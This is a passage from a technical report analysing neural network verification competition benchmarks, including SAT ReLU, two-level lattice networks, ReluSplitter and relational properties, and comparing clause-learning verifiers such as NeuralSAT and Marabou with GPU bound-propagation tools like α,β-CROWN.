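| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 46 | 34 | 40 | not entered | 28 |

α,β-CROWN comes first or ties for first in every row. How much this tells us depends on whether the queries are hard in the way the sceptic has in mind.

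### Logical formulas written as networks

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created SAT ReLU to test verifiers for bugs, so he needed queries with known answers. He generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. Each formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and 1 to 5 clauses per variable.

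Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, which has one ReLU unit per clause and two per variable. Take a formula with the single clause "a or not b or c", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. Following the construction in *Reluplex*, the clause unit computes

h = ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)) = ReLU(b − a − c).

This is 1 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only case in which the clause is false, and 0 in the other seven cases. The network's first output is y₁ = 1 − h. With more clauses, the network subtracts one h for each clause, so y₁ is 1 only if every clause is true.

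The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and this would let a tool cheat. With a = b = c = ½, h is 0 and the clause looks true. The same trick would satisfy every 3-SAT formula. The second output, y₂, prevents this by becoming positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1. One way to do so with two units per variable is to add up

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½)

over all the variables x. The expression is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so it is a satisfying assignment.

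Branch-and-bound on such a network resembles the search of a simple SAT solver. Splitting the unit ReLU(x − ½) separates x ≤ ½ from x ≥ ½, and the condition on y₂ then forces x to be 0 or 1. Suppose the search has already fixed a = 0 and b = 1. Then y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − c) = c, so y₁ cannot reach 1 in the half where c ≤ ½, and the tool discards that half. A SAT solver would also rule out c = 0, because c is the only literal left that can make the clause true. But the numerical tool does not record why a branch failed, so it cannot use that information in other branches.

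α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances. α,β-CROWN usually needed about a fifth of a second for a satisfiable formula and a second or less for an unsatisfiable one.

Formulas of this size barely test logical search. An ordinary SAT solver typically solves a random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables in milliseconds, and routinely handles industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Random formulas with about 4.3 clauses per variable become difficult at several hundred variables. A tool that searches fast enough doesn't need clause learning to solve smaller ones.

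Random formulas also suit clause learning poorly, because it works best when a problem has structure that makes a conflict in one branch recur in others. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), by NeuralSAT's developers, reports that the clauses that arise in verifying neural networks share important characteristics with industrial SAT problems. If so, results on random formulas are weak evidence of whether clause learning helps on real networks.

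NeuralSAT's times do not help either, because it took between 10.5 and 11 seconds on every unsatisfiable formula, whatever its size. The cause is probably the same fixed routine that delays its ACAS Xu proofs.

The satisfiable half was easier still. Eight tools, including NNV and n2v, which proved nothing on the other half, found all 50 satisfying assignments. A program could therefore score 100 by running one of these tools' attacks and answering "unsat" whenever the attack failed.

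SuperSimple may have done something like this by accident. It reported 31 proofs without branching and received 14 penalties on the benchmark. If the networks use the construction above, no sound tool can prove any of these properties without splitting. The upper line for ReLU(x − ½) is ½x, so a relaxation that treats each unit separately allows y₂ to be 0 when every input is ½. It also allows y₁ to be 1 there. The computed bounds can at best equal the property's limits, which is not enough for a proof, but a tiny rounding error could make it look like one. That would explain false proofs on satisfiable formulas where the attack had failed, although some of the penalties may have come from rejected counterexamples.

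α,β-CROWN uses the same library for its bounds. Its attack found every satisfying assignment, so the benchmark would not have exposed the same fault there. It can also split and call a mixed integer solver, so it had sound ways to reach all 50 of its proofs, but somebody should check them. The worry is not far-fetched: *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), which constructs queries whose answers are known from the mathematics, reports several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

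A harder version of SAT ReLU would be easy to make. It could use formulas with 300 to 500 variables near the difficult clause-to-variable ratio, including satisfiable ones with so few solutions that attacks usually miss them, and add some small industrial formulas. If GPU branch-and-bound still kept up with NeuralSAT and Marabou on those, the result would be much stronger evidence that it can handle queries that suit logical search.

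### Networks with their own fast algorithm

James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed the two-level lattice benchmark to compare a specialised algorithm with general verifiers. A two-level lattice network takes the minimum of several linear functions within each of several groups, and then the maximum over the groups. With three linear functions and two groups it might compute

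f = max(min(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), min(ℓ₂, ℓ₃)).

The competition's networks have two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and 8 to 64 linear functions, with the same number of groups as functions. The property to verify is that the output always stays above a given number or always stays below it.

To prove that f ≥ 5, for example, Ferlez's tool, FastBATLLNN, uses the straight lines along which each linear function equals 5. With 64 functions, these lines divide the plane into at most 2,081 pieces. Within a piece, each function is either above 5 everywhere or below 5 everywhere, so the tool only has to check that in each piece at least one group has all its functions above 5. The number of pieces grows roughly with the square of the number of lines, while the number of on-off combinations of ReLU units grows exponentially.

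Müller and colleagues list FastBATLLNN in ninth place out of eleven in 2022. It placed low because it entered only this one of the twelve scored benchmarks, so its rank does not measure how well its algorithm works on lattice networks. It also ran on a machine with two processor threads and 8 GB of memory, far weaker than the three-dollar machines that most other teams chose.

The tool last competed in 2023. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and SobolBox solved all 32 lattice instances, with a time limit of about ten minutes each. CORA and Bright each solved 31. General verifiers can therefore handle networks of this size without techniques specific to their structure.

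The tie is less impressive than it looks, because a two-dimensional region is easy to divide into small squares, and because SobolBox got all 20 true properties right without proving them. But among the general tools, nnenum proved only three properties and n2v proved none.

The benchmark leaves out the larger networks on which the comparison would become interesting. With 1,000 linear functions, FastBATLLNN would have to handle at most 500,501 pieces, a manageable number. A general tool would have to process a much larger network and might have to split the input square very finely near the lines where one function overtakes another. Ferlez published the code that generates the networks, so it would be easy to run both kinds of tool on larger ones.

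### Making a network harder without changing it

*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) describes ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLU units while computing the same function. The added undecided units make the network harder to verify by branch-and-bound. Nguyen also co-develops NeuralSAT.

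Take a unit whose input z lies between 3 and 7. It is always active, so it outputs z and a verifier never has to split it. The program picks a number inside that range, such as 4.5, and replaces the unit with three:

p = ReLU(z − 4.5), q = ReLU(4.5 − z), output = ReLU(p − q + 4.5).

If z is 6, then p is 1.5 and q is 0, so the output is 6. If z is 4, then p is 0 and q is 0.5, so the output is 4. The output is always z, but p and q are now both undecided.

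This loosens the bounds of a tool that bounds each unit separately. Previously, such a tool could represent the output as exactly z. With CROWN's straight lines for p and q, the best upper bound with slope 1 in z is z + 0.94. Small losses of precision like this add up over many units, and the tool has to split to recover them.

Logical reasoning should help here, because p and q are never active at the same time. Ten such replacements add 20 undecided units with about a million apparent combinations, of which only about a thousand can occur. A solver with clause learning could record the link between each pair once and reuse it throughout the search. A bound-propagation tool can also find this link, but only if it recalculates the range of q after splitting p.

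Li and Nguyen tested the method on four leading verifiers and four of the competition's older benchmarks. On fully connected networks for handwritten digits, the rewritten queries took more than five times as long on average. On some convolutional and residual networks, queries that had taken less than two minutes were still unsolved after 20 minutes. The rewritten network computes the same function, so the extra time comes entirely from how the network is written.

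The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark mixes original queries from four earlier benchmarks with rewritten versions, which get three times the time limit. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances. NeuralSAT and ACT each solved 108 and scored 90.0. PyRAT scored 78.3 and Bright scored 68.3. SuperSimple, without branching, proved 28 of the 96 true properties.

NeuralSAT, the one entrant with clause learning, beat PyRAT by 14 proofs but did not beat the best numerical tools, on a benchmark that its own team had proposed and that seems to suit it. We cannot tell how much of either gap comes from rewriting the queries, because a tool that fails on an original query will probably fail on the rewritten one too. A better measure would be how much each tool slows down from the original query to the rewritten one. If clause learning works as intended, NeuralSAT should slow down less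 than α,β-CROWN, even if it is slower on the original.

### Properties that compare two networks

Until 2026, the competition's file format also limited the possible queries. VNN-LIB 1.0 could describe only the inputs and outputs of one run of one network, so it could not directly express properties that involve two runs, such as that two networks agree or that raising an input never lowers the output.

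Benchmark authors sometimes worked around such limits by building part of the property into the network. The taxiing benchmark, LinearizeNN, compared the output with a formula in the inputs, so its networks had an added connection that carried the inputs to the output layer. The power-grid researchers put sines and cosines into their networks because the format had none. These workarounds made the networks more complicated and favoured tools that could read unusual ones.

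VNN-LIB 2.0 removes these limits and also allows nonlinear formulas. It has a formal grammar and parsers in several programming languages, so teams no longer have to write their own parsers, which interpreted the same file in slightly different ways.

Comparisons between runs are also difficult because, to get tight bounds, a tool has to track how the units in one run relate to those in the other. We can read the earlier function ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(2x) as the difference between two tiny networks that always agree. A tool that bounds each network separately can only show that they differ by at most 1, because it ignores that the two units switch on together. Comparing two full ACAS Xu networks involves 600 ReLUs and many such relationships.

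*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a numerical tool can also use the links that seem to make these queries suit logical search. Its program, SABRE, splits on relations between neurons instead of on individual neurons. On traffic-sign networks it solved 33 instances, against 23 and 24 for two versions that split individual neurons, and on one set of handwritten-digit networks it solved roughly twice as many. By the paper's own account the method is not complete, so it may leave some queries unsettled however long it runs. The experiment suggests that what a tool splits on can matter as much as whether it learns clauses.

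Three of the new benchmarks provide only limited evidence on this point:

- On monotonic ACAS Xu, which has 50 instances, four tools found 50 counterexamples each and CORA found 47. Nobody proved anything, so the benchmark tested attacks only.
- On Smart Turn, another set of 50, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found a counterexample to every property, and no other tool scored.
- On isomorphic ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN scored 100, PyRAT 80, Vibecheck 76 and CORA 64.

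Isomorphic ACAS Xu is the most useful of them, because most of its properties are true. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description from its proposers when they published their report, though its name suggests a comparison between equivalent networks. It is also one of the few benchmarks on which the usual order changes. PyRAT proved 40 properties and Vibecheck proved 34, although PyRAT found none of the four counterexamples.

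PyRAT's developers credit their "relational zonotopic domains" for its handling of the new properties. A zonotope can use the same adjustable number in both networks, which keeps them linked. This strength comes from how PyRAT represents sets of values and did not require clause learning. α,β-CROWN still proved six more properties than PyRAT.

NeuralSAT entered only the regular track, so no tool with clause learning was in these comparisons. Only four tools scored on isomorphic ACAS Xu, and the format was new to all of them, so the order could easily change as other teams add support.

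### Marabou and clause learning outside the competition

Marabou has been absent since 2025, so the competition's evidence about SMT-based verifiers comes almost entirely from NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues describe NeuralSAT as an implementation of DPLL(T), the framework behind general SMT solvers such as Z3, that replaces the usual arithmetic solver with a network-bounding method. Its results therefore don't show how a tool like Marabou would perform, since Marabou does more exact arithmetic on each case and ran without a GPU.

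*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) lets Marabou reuse conclusions from one query in the next. Suppose Marabou is used to find the largest change to an image that a classifier can withstand. It first allows changes of up to 0.02 per pixel and finds that two particular units cannot both be active. If it then tries 0.01, every allowed image was also allowed before, so the two units still cannot both be active and Marabou can skip that combination from the start. If it tries 0.03, the earlier conclusion may no longer hold.

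The paper tests this on three tasks: finding such a limit, verifying a property by dividing the input region, and finding a smallest set of input features that determines the network's answer. Reusing conflicts made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast as it was without reuse. This gain is modest, and comparing Marabou with itself does not show that it has caught up with α,β-CROWN. The competition could not have measured the gain because it restarts every tool for each instance.

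The strongest evidence for Marabou is still König and colleagues' study, in which it was the only CPU tool to solve 784 of the queries about handwritten digits. Running the current versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN on those queries, allowing an hour per query, would cost at most about $2,400 per tool at the competition's prices. Marabou's answers would need an independent check, given its past faults.

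NeuralSAT's developers could also use the same queries to measure how much clause learning contributes, by running the tool twice on the same machine, with learning on and off. If the two versions solved nearly the same queries, clause learning would contribute little on these networks, and NeuralSAT's good results would be further evidence for fast bounding on a GPU. If the version without learning lost many proofs, and α,β-CROWN could not find them either, researchers would have their first set of real networks on which logical search proves queries that bound propagation does not.
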